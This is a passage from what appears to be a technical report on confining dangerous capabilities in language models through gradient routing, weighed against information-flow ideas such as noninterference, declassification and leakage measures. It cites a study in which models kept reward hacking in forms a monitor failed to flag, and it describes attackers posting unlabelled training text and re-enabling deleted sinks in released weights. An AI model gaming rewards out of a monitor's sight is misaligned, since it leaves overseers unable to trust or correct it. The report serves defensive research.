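Suppose a developer closed every one of these channels, so that the core came out the same whatever the restricted texts contained. The core could still learn virology from the general data if the labels missed some virology papers, or if a model can work out virology from texts about other things. Noninterference is therefore not sufficient for confinement. It is not necessary either, because a core can depend on the restricted data in ways that have nothing to do with virology.

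### When labels miss examples

Noninterference protects only data labeled as restricted. A virology paper without that label counts as general data, so the core may learn everything in it without violating the definition.

To measure how much this matters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, both general and restricted, and trained 400-million-parameter models by three methods. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated all the unlabelled text as general. Both methods kept the labelled restricted data out of the core completely, except in a few settings tuned partly on restricted text. With GRAM, labelled restricted text updated the core about half the time. On unlabelled batches, GRAM switched on every module and updated them all along with the core.

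The researchers then deleted the modules and calculated the compute ratio on the restricted domains. This ratio is the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss, so a lower ratio means better removal. Filtering and FT-LoRA both scored 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.60. Ranking the three methods by noninterference would have put GRAM last, although it removed the most capability.

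The comparison is imperfect. GRAM worked well here only after Roland and colleagues changed its architecture, shrinking the core's MLPs to 95% of the normal width and each module to 1.25%. The scores also come from before any fine-tuning, so a core that had learned to rely on its modules for virology would look the same as one that had never learned any virology. The core had not come to rely on its modules for general text, since GRAM scored 0.96 there with every module deleted, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

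SGTM has a similar advantage. In their bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish stories that lacked a label. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few unlabelled stories got through, while SGTM's dropped more slowly. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, a filtered model would have learned from all of those roughly 144 million tokens, but the SGTM core was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

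Shilov and colleagues also simulated classifiers of varying quality. Filtering matched SGTM at removing the model's Spanish ability only when the classifier caught all the Spanish text, and SGTM's advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM did make the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the SGTM model's final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through its training.

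Cloud and colleagues had found the same pattern with their forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after they fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories. The routed model's performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text they had routed.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on labelled examples first gives the module features that are useful for a broader topic. Those features then help to predict unlabelled examples on that topic, which leaves less error to correct. As a result, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

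The two-parameter network from the discussion of masked gradients illustrates this. Its prediction is a + b, where a is the core and b is the module. Both start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. A restricted example with target 1, labelled as restricted, updates only b, which becomes 0.5. A second copy has lost that label, so it updates both parameters. Because the prediction is still 0.5 too low, each parameter rises by 0.25. After the developer deletes b, the core predicts 0.25.

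In the strictly isolated version, b is off for every example without a restricted label. The model therefore predicts 0 on the unlabelled copy, and a rises to 0.5, so the isolated core has learned twice as much of the restricted task as the leaky one. With three labelled examples before the unlabelled copy, b would reach 0.875 and the leaky core would learn only 0.0625, while the isolated core would still learn 0.5.

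This protection depends on an implicit flow. The core learns less from the unlabelled example because the module has already learned from labelled ones. If the labelled examples had been blank, b would have stayed at 0 and the core would have learned the full 0.5. If a training method makes the core independent of the labelled restricted data, those data cannot reduce what the core learns from unlabelled copies.

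DEMix, the earlier design with a separate expert for each domain, fits this account. It uses only one expert per layer for each prediction, so the general expert had to learn the unlabelled forest stories alone. In Cloud and colleagues' tests with incomplete labels, removing the forest expert lowered the loss on forest stories. The forest expert had trained only on the labelled forest stories, while the general expert had trained on the unlabelled ones and on the much larger set of other stories.

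### How good the evidence for absorption is

The earliest evidence comes from a 303-million-parameter model that Cloud and colleagues trained so that, in 13 of its 20 layers, the gradients from predicting the token "California" could pass through only one entry of the running vector. The tokens whose output vectors lined up best with that entry were variants of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which they had routed. This shows that related concepts gathered in that entry, but not that they were missing from the rest of the vector. The names of American states probably have similar output vectors in any language model, so some of this clustering might have happened without absorption.

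Another of their experiments comes closer to removing a capability. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first hurt performance on all text, slightly more on general web text than on a collection of hazardous biology texts. The researchers repaired the model with brief training on general text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. Its loss on biology was still 0.18 above the original model's, compared with 0.03 on general text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the gap on biology was still 0.17, so the effect had spread well beyond those tokens.

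Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masks, and measured how strongly test stories in each language would update each set of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish stories mostly updated the module and English stories mostly updated the core, but the core's updates from Spanish were only a little smaller than its updates from English. This is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish the core learned from unlabelled stories. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, and leave that for later work.

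Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, are more doubtful. They studied reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning earns reward in ways its developer did not intend. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a finished model. An automatic monitor flags some of the hacks. The flagged hacks update only one adapter, which the researchers delete after training.

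Ward and colleagues separate two effects that Cloud and colleagues combine. In what they call inoculation, the removable adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, so training on the hack produces a smaller update to all parameters. They use "absorption" only when a smaller share of the update goes to the parameters that remain after the adapter is removed. By these definitions, the toy network above demonstrates inoculation, because the unlabelled example moved a and b by the same amount. In exploratory measurements, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

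Roland and colleagues call absorption a candidate mechanism for GRAM's result with missing labels, and they list whether it will hold up under direct investigation as an open question. It doesn't matter much for the comparison with noninterference which effect is responsible, because both make what the core learns depend on what the module has learned. A strictly isolated core therefore can't benefit from either.

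Which labels are missing matters more. Most of these experiments removed labels without regard to content, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. Ward and colleagues gave their monitors such blind spots. In one of six small environments, a model answering questions about colours earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor never flagged "indeed". When the researchers filtered out flagged answers, the models in these environments kept hacking, almost always in forms the monitor missed. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method they tried, but they also penalised some flagged answers directly, so routing may not explain all of the reduction.

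They warn that the method can fail if what the removable adapter learns from flagged hacks does not carry over to unflagged ones. The same could happen with virology. A classifier might flag papers about viruses but miss laboratory protocols that never name a virus, and a module trained on the papers might do little to stop the core from learning the protocols.

### What general data can teach

Even with perfect labels, a model could infer restricted information from the general data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a language model fine-tuned only on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. If a developer had restricted every text that gave the city's name, the resulting model would have satisfied noninterference but still been able to name the city. The model had already learned about Paris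 before the fine-tuning, so it was piecing together one fact rather than acquiring a skill from scratch. But much dangerous expertise may consist of facts that a model can piece together.

Cloud and colleagues use biological weapons as an example. General biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build one, so a model trained without the texts about weapons might still work out the rest. Removing enough biology to prevent this would make the model useless for biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

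*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on a dataset with no images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe images. The paper argues that neither images missed by the filter nor the use of synthetic training images explains this, and with real images the rate of unsafe output rose to 23.1%. Fine-tuning on a set of images that four separate judges rated entirely safe increased the rate for every model. Producing unsafe images is closer to a behaviour than to an expert skill, so virology might not follow the same pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. One possible reason is that filtering for a narrow target leaves more related material in the general data.

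### When dependence is harmless

Information from restricted data can reach the core without helping it with the restricted capability, although the argument that noninterference is necessary for confinement assumes otherwise. Suppose the last bit of one core parameter records whether the restricted data contain an odd or an even number of documents with the word "capsid". An observer could read that bit off the core, so noninterference fails, but nobody could use it to do virology.

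Larger dependences can be harmless too. The core might learn from virology papers how scientists format citations, but it could equally have learned that from physics papers. The embedding table in SGTM's bilingual model learned directly from Spanish text but evidently held little usable Spanish. Dependence can even reduce the capability, as it does with absorption.

Isolation and confinement can therefore occur in any combination. In the table below, "confined" refers only to the capability's absence from the core.

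| Data isolated? | Capability confined? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A core trained only on English stories and then frozen, with an adapter that learns Spanish |
| Yes | No | Filtering with half the labels missing, which scored 0.85 on the restricted domains |
| No | Yes | SGTM's bilingual model with perfect labels, whose embeddings learned from Spanish text |
| No | No | GRAM on children's stories when every restricted batch updates the core, which scored 0.89 on deleted topics |

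### A criterion for the capability itself

Cryptographers face a similar problem, because most ciphertexts depend on the secret message. Their definitions of security often compare the real system with an ideal one. An encryption scheme is secure in this sense if an attacker with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing more about a message with its ciphertext than without it. The ciphertext may depend on the message as long as the dependence is useless to such an attacker. These definitions are called simulation-based because the proof typically shows how an attacker in the ideal system could simulate what the real attacker does.

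The criterion below applies the same idea to confinement and is original to this report. The developer first specifies a family T of restricted tasks and a class 𝒜 of attackers, with limits on their data, computing power and access to the model. Let S(t, A, M) be the average score, from 0 to 1, that attacker A achieves on task t with model M. The average is over the random choices in both the attack and the model's training. The ablated model confines the capability, relative to a reference model, if for every task t in T

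best S(t, A, ablated) ≤ best S(t, A, reference) + ε

where each "best" is over all attackers in 𝒜 and ε is the largest gain the developer will tolerate. In addition, an authorised user of the intact model must score at least τ on every task in T. On a separate list of general tasks, the ablated model must score no more than δ below the reference model. Without this last condition, a network that ablation had wrecked would pass.

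For example, suppose T is a set of virology troubleshooting problems, and 𝒜 contains everyone who can fine-tune the model on up to a million tokens. If the best attack scores 0.31 with the reference model and 0.34 with the ablated one, the gain is 0.03, which is acceptable if ε is 0.05. The comparison uses the best attack on each model rather than the same attack on both, because an attack tuned to one network's weights may not work on another's.

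Parameter-level noninterference is a special case of the new criterion. If the reference model is the one that training would have produced from the same general data with blanks in place of the restricted texts, noninterference makes ε 0 for every task and every attacker without inside information about the training run. The new criterion is weaker because it allows the core to depend on the restricted data, as long as the dependence doesn't help the specified attackers with the specified tasks. It also allows the ablated model to be worse than the reference model at restricted tasks.

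The requirement that the module be useful matters in practice. In its default form, SGTM was so strict that the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before ablation, performing like an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the module and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' down-projections as well. This reduced the compute shortfall before ablation to 30%. After ablation, the shortfall was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. A biosecurity laboratory would much prefer the looser version, but that version passes only if the developer's ε allows for the somewhat weaker removal.

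### Choosing the reference model

Whether a model passes depends almost entirely on the reference model. In Roland and colleagues' test with half the labels missing, the filtered model would pass perfectly if the reference were a model trained on whatever the filter let through, because the two would be the same model. The reference has to be trained using better labels than the method under test had. Researchers can easily arrange this in an experiment by hiding labels from the method and using them for the reference. A developer working with real data has no perfect labels to hide, but could pay experts to label a smaller dataset carefully and compare the methods on that.

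Even with better labels, a developer has to decide where the restricted subject ends. Shilov and colleagues filtered Wikipedia in two ways. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The ablated SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it was equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute, compared with 7% less for the weakly filtered model and 67% less for the strictly filtered one. If the developer counts medicine among the general tasks, SGTM could easily pass when compared with the strictly filtered model and fail when compared with the weakly filtered one.

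The result can also depend on how many fine-tuning steps the attacker can run. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, SGTM resisted fine-tuning better than the strict filter for about the first 100 steps. Over the whole test, it resisted for only about as long as the weak filter. SGTM therefore compares more favourably with the strict filter if the attacker can run 50 steps than if the attacker can run 300.

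A reasonable reference is a model that the developer would be willing to release. Passing would then mean that the ablated model is hardly more dangerous than one the developer has already accepted. If the reference model should know medicine, the weak filter gives a better reference. A filter that removes single tokens rather than whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), might be better still.

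This rule also covers capabilities that general data already teach. On the children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.77 on deleted topics and filtering averaged 0.78. GRAM passes easily on this measure, but both models can predict the "deleted" stories quite well. That is harmless for children's stories, but for virology it would mean that the ablated model was dangerous, though no more so than the reference model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes such a case, in which people could reverse the effects of filtering with relatively few resources.

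A developer can guard against this by also requiring that no attacker in 𝒜 score above an absolute limit κ with the ablated model. If a model passes the comparison but fails this requirement, improving the masks won't help much, because the model learns too much from the general data. The developer then has to restrict more of that data or rely on other safeguards.

### Tasks that nobody listed

A security researcher might object that this criterion gives up the best feature of noninterference, which is that it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. Suppose T covers only human diseases, and years after an open-weight release someone uses the model to engineer a virus that kills wheat. The criterion does not limit what the core learns about that task, whereas noninterference would have prevented the restricted papers from helping with wheat viruses or anything else.

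This is a serious objection, but noninterference also depends on a choice of tasks, which is made in the data labels, where it is harder to see. Lampson's customer could point to the confidential data, but a developer who wants to confine virology has to decide which of billions of documents teach it. If the people writing the labelling rules think only about human diseases, papers on wheat viruses will go into the general data, and the core can learn from them without violating noninterference.

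The developer can also define T more broadly, without listing every task, as any task on which a model trained with the restricted data outperforms the reference model by a stated margin. Tasks involving wheat viruses would then belong to T if the restricted papers helped with them, even if nobody had thought of those tasks. Testing would still require specific tasks, however, so a model could pass every test without meeting the definition.

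Noninterference still guarantees that text labelled as restricted gave the core no help with any task, including tasks nobody has imagined, which no amount of testing can establish. But a developer who requires it has to give up absorption, and with it the protection against restricted text that lacks the label. The case for strict isolation gets stronger as the labels improve, but in the Spanish experiment they had to be almost perfect. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did even when only 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from medicine.

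## Declassification: knowledge the core is allowed to share

Strict isolation keeps the core from learning even the ordinary biology in virology papers, such as how cell membranes work. One option, also used for PIN checkers and censuses, is declassification, the deliberate release of a specified part of a secret. Here, declassification would let the core learn the ordinary biology, but only if someone could specify what that includes.

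### What strict separation costs

Shilov and colleagues trained the weakly filtered model on Wikipedia, with extra text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science in place of the biology articles. The model still had a 7% compute shortfall on those three subjects, so the biology articles evidently contain something useful for learning them that the extra text did not supply.

The results for GRAM are less clear. In the test with half the labels missing, a model trained on perfectly filtered data had a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text, lower than GRAM's or the leaky filter's. Roland and colleagues think the restricted text probably helped the other models with general text. But in their larger main experiment, perfectly filtered models averaged 0.99, so the benefit may be small when restricted text is only 1% of the total.

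Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a much larger loss in performance. To stop a model from memorising repeated texts, they let those texts update only designated neurons and all other texts update only the rest. Even with all its neurons, the model predicted new text clearly worse than an ordinary one. Deleting the designated neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew during training. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that neurons can come to depend on each other even if they learn from separate data. Their experiments are an extreme case, because the repeated texts were natural prose that taught mostly general skills, while virology papers contain more knowledge that the core doesn't need.

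### Four questions about a release

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort definitions of safe release by which of four questions each definition addresses. The right-hand column below, which is original to this report, shows how each question applies to confinement.

| Question | Example in a program | Counterpart in a confined network |
|---|---|---|
| What comes out? | The average salary, but no individual salaries | A specified body of ordinary biology |
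| Who controls it? | The owner of the data | The capability profile, which lists a user's modules |
| Where does it happen? | At marked points in the code | In shared embeddings, or in the restricted batches that p_as lets through |
| When does it happen? | After a customer has paid for a software key | After a patch for a security flaw is available |

A declassification policy that restricts only one aspect of a release, such as how much is revealed, can fail badly on another, such as who controls it. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record at most four digits of a customer's card number per purchase. The policy does not specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can request different ones each time until the shop has revealed the whole number.

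Capability profiles restrict who can use the modules, but every user gets the core, so any knowledge released into it reaches the least trusted user as well. A developer can also withhold a module until a patch is ready, but cannot remove knowledge from the core after publishing it.

### Specifying what may come out

Delimited release, a definition by Sabelfeld and Myers, addresses the first question. The designer writes a function e of the program's memory, and the value of e may become public. The program c satisfies delimited release if, for all memories µ and ν,

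µ ∼L ν and e(µ) = e(ν) together imply c(µ) ∼L c(ν)

If the released function e has the same value for two secrets, the public output must be the same for both. Suppose e is the average of three salaries, which are 30, 40 and 50 in one memory and 35, 40 and 45 in the other. A program that prints the average prints 40 both times, so it passes. A program that prints the highest salary prints 50 and then 45, so it fails. If e is a constant, the definition reduces to ordinary noninterference.

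For training, the corresponding condition is

core(G, R, s) = core(G, R′, s) whenever e(R) = e(R′)

where G is the general data, R and R′ are two versions of the restricted data, and s is the seed. A developer can satisfy it by construction. Experts mark the passages in the restricted papers that anybody may learn from, and e(R) consists of those passages. The developer trains the core on G and e(R), freezes it, and then trains the module on all of R. Two sets of papers with the same approved passages will produce the same core.

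This works because e selects text. But developers want to release knowledge, and nobody has a function that takes in virology papers and returns the ordinary biology in them. Even with such a function, the condition would be hard to meet. Two sets of papers might contain the same cell biology in different words, so that e(R) = e(R′), but ordinary training would produce different parameters. The developer would have to convert the knowledge into one standard text before training, or settle for comparing what attackers can do with each core.

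Passages approved one by one might also together imply a dangerous step that none of them states. The core could then learn that step without violating delimited release. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate this weakness with encryption. Suppose a program is allowed to release e, an encrypted copy of the secret, and different secrets always have different encrypted copies. Two memories that agree on e then have the same secret, so delimited release lets the program publish the secret itself, however hard it is to work out from e.

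Some knowledge can't be released in a safe form. Growing a virus in cell culture is part of making some vaccines, and it could also be part of making a weapon. Roland and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and they warn that when dangerous and desirable capabilities overlap substantially, there may be no method that separates them cleanly. The developer then has to decide whether cell culture belongs in e, which depends on how much risk is acceptable and can't be settled mathematically.

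### Naming a channel

A policy can also specify the route by which information may be released without specifying what may be released. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Message bodies pass through an encryption unit, while headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them. Information may pass from the private side to the network only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

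Ordinary noninterference cannot express this rule, because it requires the network to see the same thing whether or not the private side did anything. Intransitive noninterference, in the form that Rushby takes from Haigh and Young, removes fewer commands from the history. For an observer u and a history w, it requires

out(w, u) = out(ipurge(w, u), u)

where ipurge deletes a command only if its effects had no permitted route to u. Suppose A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. In the history (A saves file 1), (B sends a report), (A saves file 2), B acted after the first command, so C may see the effects of file 1. No command from B follows the second save, so ipurge deletes it, and file 2 must make no difference to what C sees.

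The definition does not limit what B passes on. A bypass that copied entire messages onto the network would satisfy it, and Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate units must do is a separate problem.

Neither SGTM's looser settings nor GRAM's p_as specifies what restricted text may teach the core. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text update the embeddings, they specified only which parameters it could influence the core through. GRAM's p_as sets only the random share of restricted batches that can influence the core.

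Let g be the gradient that a restricted batch would give the core. Imagine splitting it into a part that teaches ordinary biology and a part that teaches virology, although nobody knows how to compute such a split. The average gradient reaching the core is

p_as × g = p_as × g_biology + p_as × g_virology

Lowering p_as shrinks both parts by the same factor. AdamW then rescales the steps, but the rescaling doesn't depend on what the model learns from them. A release specified by content would let the first part through and block the second.

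Repetition weakens even the limit on quantity. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, p_as was 0.5 and each virology text appeared about three times. If each appearance had an independent chance of updating the core, a given text had a probability of about 1 − 0.5³, or 7/8, of updating it at least once. Similarly, in the card-number attack, each purchase reveals only part of the number, but the attacker eventually gets all of it.

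An authorised channel also makes accidental leaks harder to notice. One of Sabelfeld and Sands's principles, non-occlusion, is that permitted releases should not hide other leaks. They judge that delimited release violates this principle. GRAM with p_as above 0 violates it too, because if the core depends on the virology papers, the developer can't tell whether p_as or a faulty mask is responsible.

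### The measured trade-offs

Loosening SGTM's masks cut the intact Wikipedia model's compute shortfall on biology from 85% to 30%. The loosely masked model had a shortfall of 3% on the neighbouring subjects and was about 1% better than an ordinary model on general knowledge.

An ordinary model would need 12% of its training compute to match the loosely masked model on biology after ablation, compared with 5% for the filtered model and 1% for the fully masked one. These figures correspond to shortfalls of 88%, 95% and 99%. By this measure, the loosely masked model kept more than twice as much biology as the filtered one.

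It is hard to tell how much of this came from the shared parameters, because Shilov and colleagues also enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per layer and changed how much general text they treated as confidently labelled. In a separate comparison, they kept the module small and shared either the down-projections alone or the down-projections and all the attention heads. Both versions ended with better general performance than full masking, but at any given level of general performance they removed less biology knowledge than full masking or either filter did.

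GRAM's results on children's stories show what happens at the extremes of each setting. All the scores are compute ratios.

| Setting | General stories | Permitted topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_as = 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| p_as = 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| p_cr = 0 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| p_cr = 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

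The general scores in the p_cr rows are for the core alone, while those in the p_as rows are averages over five capability profiles. Raising p_as improved every score, including the two that should stay low. The gain was 0.20 on deleted topics, against 0.07 on general stories. At p_as = 1, a short fine-tuning run restored performance on the deleted topics almost to the level of an ordinary model. One would expect this from a channel that does not select by content.

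Raising p_cr, which switches modules on for more of the general text, also lowered the score on permitted topics because the modules became less specialised. Roland and colleagues recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for p_as and 0.2 to 0.5 for p_cr. They also varied the split between general and restricted text when training FT-LoRA, which has a frozen base. Its score on deleted topics stayed between about 0.69 and 0.74, since restricted text cannot change the frozen base.

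### Attackers who influence the release

Much training text comes from the open web, where anyone can add to it. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed for programs, requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more about its secrets than one who only watches. In training, the attacker contributes some text a. The condition then requires that if the cores from R and R′ are identical when a is blank, they are also identical for every other a.

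The two-parameter network from earlier sections, whose prediction is a core weight plus a module weight, can violate this condition. In this version, also constructed for this report, a restricted example with target r moves the module weight from 0 to 0.5r. A confidently labelled general example with target 1 then trains the core weight with the module off, and the core weight becomes 0.5 whatever the value of r. An attacker then posts another text with target 1, which the classifier leaves unlabelled, so SGTM trains on it with the module on. If r was 1, the prediction is already correct and the core weight stays at 0.5. If r was 3, the prediction is 2 and the core weight falls to 0. The attacker has made the core depend on the secret r by posting a text that contains nothing dangerous.

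A simpler way for an attacker to get virology into a released model is to publish it in forms that the classifier will miss. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious texts needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models may need more accurate classifiers. Absorption should help, but only if the module has already learned something similar. Honest labelling errors can have the same effect as an attack.

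A policy that requires robustness must still specify what information may be released. As Sabelfeld and Sands point out, robustness allows any leak that an attacker cannot affect. A core trained openly on every virology paper could therefore satisfy it.

For ordinary programs, a compiler can enforce robustness. *The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) describes a type system in which a programmer can mark a neural network as off limits to untrusted input, and the compiler rejects any code that breaks the rule. The paper also gives a machine-checked proof that the system supports robust declassification without weakening noninterference, although most earlier researchers thought some weakening was unavoidable. The guarantee depends on the data being tagged correctly, but pages scraped from the web have no tags.

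### Releasing what other sources also teach

The closest thing to release by content is NULLs, a design described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). The design is meant to let developers delete what a model learned from only one source and keep everything it also learned from others. A source can be a single article, a publisher or a group of texts on one topic.

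They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Every MLP layer had 500 shared neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. The article's title seeded a random number generator that picked 100 sinks, and only those sinks were on while the model trained on that article. Two articles have only 1.25 sinks in common on average. Giving every article 100 neurons of its own would take 600 million neurons per layer.

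No mask stops an article from updating the shared neurons, so the separation depends on interference between articles. When an article contains a fact that appears nowhere else, both the shared neurons and the article's sinks start to learn it. Every other article then updates the shared neurons in other directions, while each sink is active for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct, and what the shared neurons had learned of the fact fades. A common fact stays in the shared neurons because many articles reinforce it.

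To test this, Ghosal and colleagues turned articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones. They then switched off an article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar article. For 200 sampled facts shared by several articles, the scores hardly changed. For 200 facts from single articles, most scores dropped sharply towards zero. Some did not, but a model retrained without the article could usually answer those questions too, presumably by inference. Post-hoc unlearning damaged knowledge of the shared facts about as fast as knowledge of the article's own.

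A second experiment tested deleting the seven Harry Potter books, which were mixed into 3.8 billion tokens of training text. With the books' sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. The two models also learned the books at the same rate during fine-tuning, whereas ten steps undid post-hoc unlearning. On four standard benchmarks, NULLs averaged 0.560 and an ordinary model 0.555, so the design did not visibly reduce general ability.

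In delimited release, e would be the part of a source that other sources also contain. NULLs only approximates this, because nothing guarantees that the shared neurons forget the rest. When Ghosal and colleagues shrank the pool of sinks so that articles had more of them in common, the gap between the ablated and retrained models widened slightly. They interpret this as leakage into the shared neurons. In *Memorization Sinks*, which introduced the architecture, the separation was less complete. Dropping the sinks closed a little over half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, so some of the memorised material probably stayed in the shared neurons.

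A rule based on repetition also does not depend on how dangerous the knowledge is. If every virology article is its own source, a dangerous method that 50 of them describe counts as common knowledge and stays in the shared neurons. A developer could treat all virology as one source, as with the Harry Potter books, but would then depend on labels again. Virology articles filed under other sources, or copies that an attacker posted elsewhere, would make the method look widely shared. *Memorization Sinks* reports that the design tolerates errors in up to 10% of its source labels, but it tested this on memorised texts, not skills. SGTM's version with shared attention and down-projections, which Shilov and colleagues say closely resembles *Memorization Sinks*, was among those that removed biology less well than filtering. However, it had one module for a whole subject rather than a pool of overlapping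 sinks.

If the weights are released, an attacker who knows an article's title and how the generator works can switch that article's sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest permanently zeroing a source's sinks, though their experiments only switch them off. Because articles share sinks, each deletion removes about 1/80 of the remaining pool for every article, and 55 deletions would leave only about half of it ((79/80)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.5). Permanent deletion therefore suits a few large sources, such as all of virology, better than thousands of single articles.

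## Measuring how much has leaked

The alternative to declassification is to measure the leak and accept it if it is small. That works only if a small measurement means a small danger, and the most natural measures don't guarantee this.

### Bits and guesses

Researchers usually define leakage as the reduction in an observer's uncertainty about the secret:

leakage = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty

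The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the observer gives to the secret s. The unit is the bit. A PIN that is equally likely to be any of 10,000 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Let H(S | O) be the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen the output O. The leakage is then H(S) − H(S | O), the mutual information between S and O. A PIN checker's answer to one guess leaks about 0.0015 bits on average. A program that satisfies noninterference leaks 0 bits, as Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, points out, because its output is independent of the secret.

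In 2009 Geoffrey Smith showed that mutual information can rank two programs in the wrong order. Ngo and Huisman (2013), in *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs*, describe his example with a random 64-bit secret S. An "all-or-nothing" program publishes S if S is a multiple of 8, and otherwise publishes 1. A "nine-bit" program always publishes the last nine bits of S.

The all-or-nothing program publishes 1 with probability 7/8, and publishes each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Its leakage is therefore

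7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits

The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The nine-bit program always leaves 55 bits unknown, although its leak of 9 bits makes it look slightly worse.

Smith's alternative is min-entropy leakage, which depends on the observer's best chance of guessing the secret in one try:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance after seeing the output / chance before)

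The "chance after" is an average over the possible outputs. Smith (2011) notes that it equals one minus the Bayes risk, the probability that the best guess is wrong. The last row of the table was added for this report.

| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing S in one try | Just over 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |
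| Chance of guessing S in 2⁵⁵ tries | About 0.127 | 1 |

The two measures disagree more as the secret gets longer. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, generalises the example to a secret of 8k bits. The two programs' mutual information differs by less than one bit (k + 0.169 and k + 1), while their min-entropy leakage is 8k − 3 and k + 1.

Min-entropy leakage can also give two programs the same score when one exposes a secret much faster under repeated use. Suppose one program checks whether a four-digit PIN is 1234, and another checks whether it is at least 5000. Both double the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so both leak one bit of min-entropy. But someone who can repeat the "at least" question with different numbers will find the PIN within 14 questions, whereas repeating the first check with different PINs could take thousands.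 Mutual information distinguishes the two programs, because it is 0.0015 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. Ngo and Huisman conclude that no single measure is likely to suit every case.

The ranking also depends on the attacker. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies to Smith that either of his programs can be the safer one, depending on the distribution of secrets and the number of guesses allowed. An attacker with 2⁵⁵ guesses always finds the secret with the nine-bit program but usually fails with the all-or-nothing one. If the attacker already knows that the secret is odd, the all-or-nothing program always publishes 1 and leaks nothing.

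### Scoring guesses by their usefulness

These measures treat all parts of a secret as equally valuable. A more flexible one, g-leakage, lets the analyst choose a function g(w, s), the gain to an attacker who takes action w when the secret is s. The attacker's prospects before seeing any output are

V = max over w of Σ p(s) g(w, s)

and g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the average value of V after the output and its value before. If g is 1 for a correct guess of the whole secret and 0 otherwise, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, study this family of measures and the axioms that a measure of information flow should satisfy.

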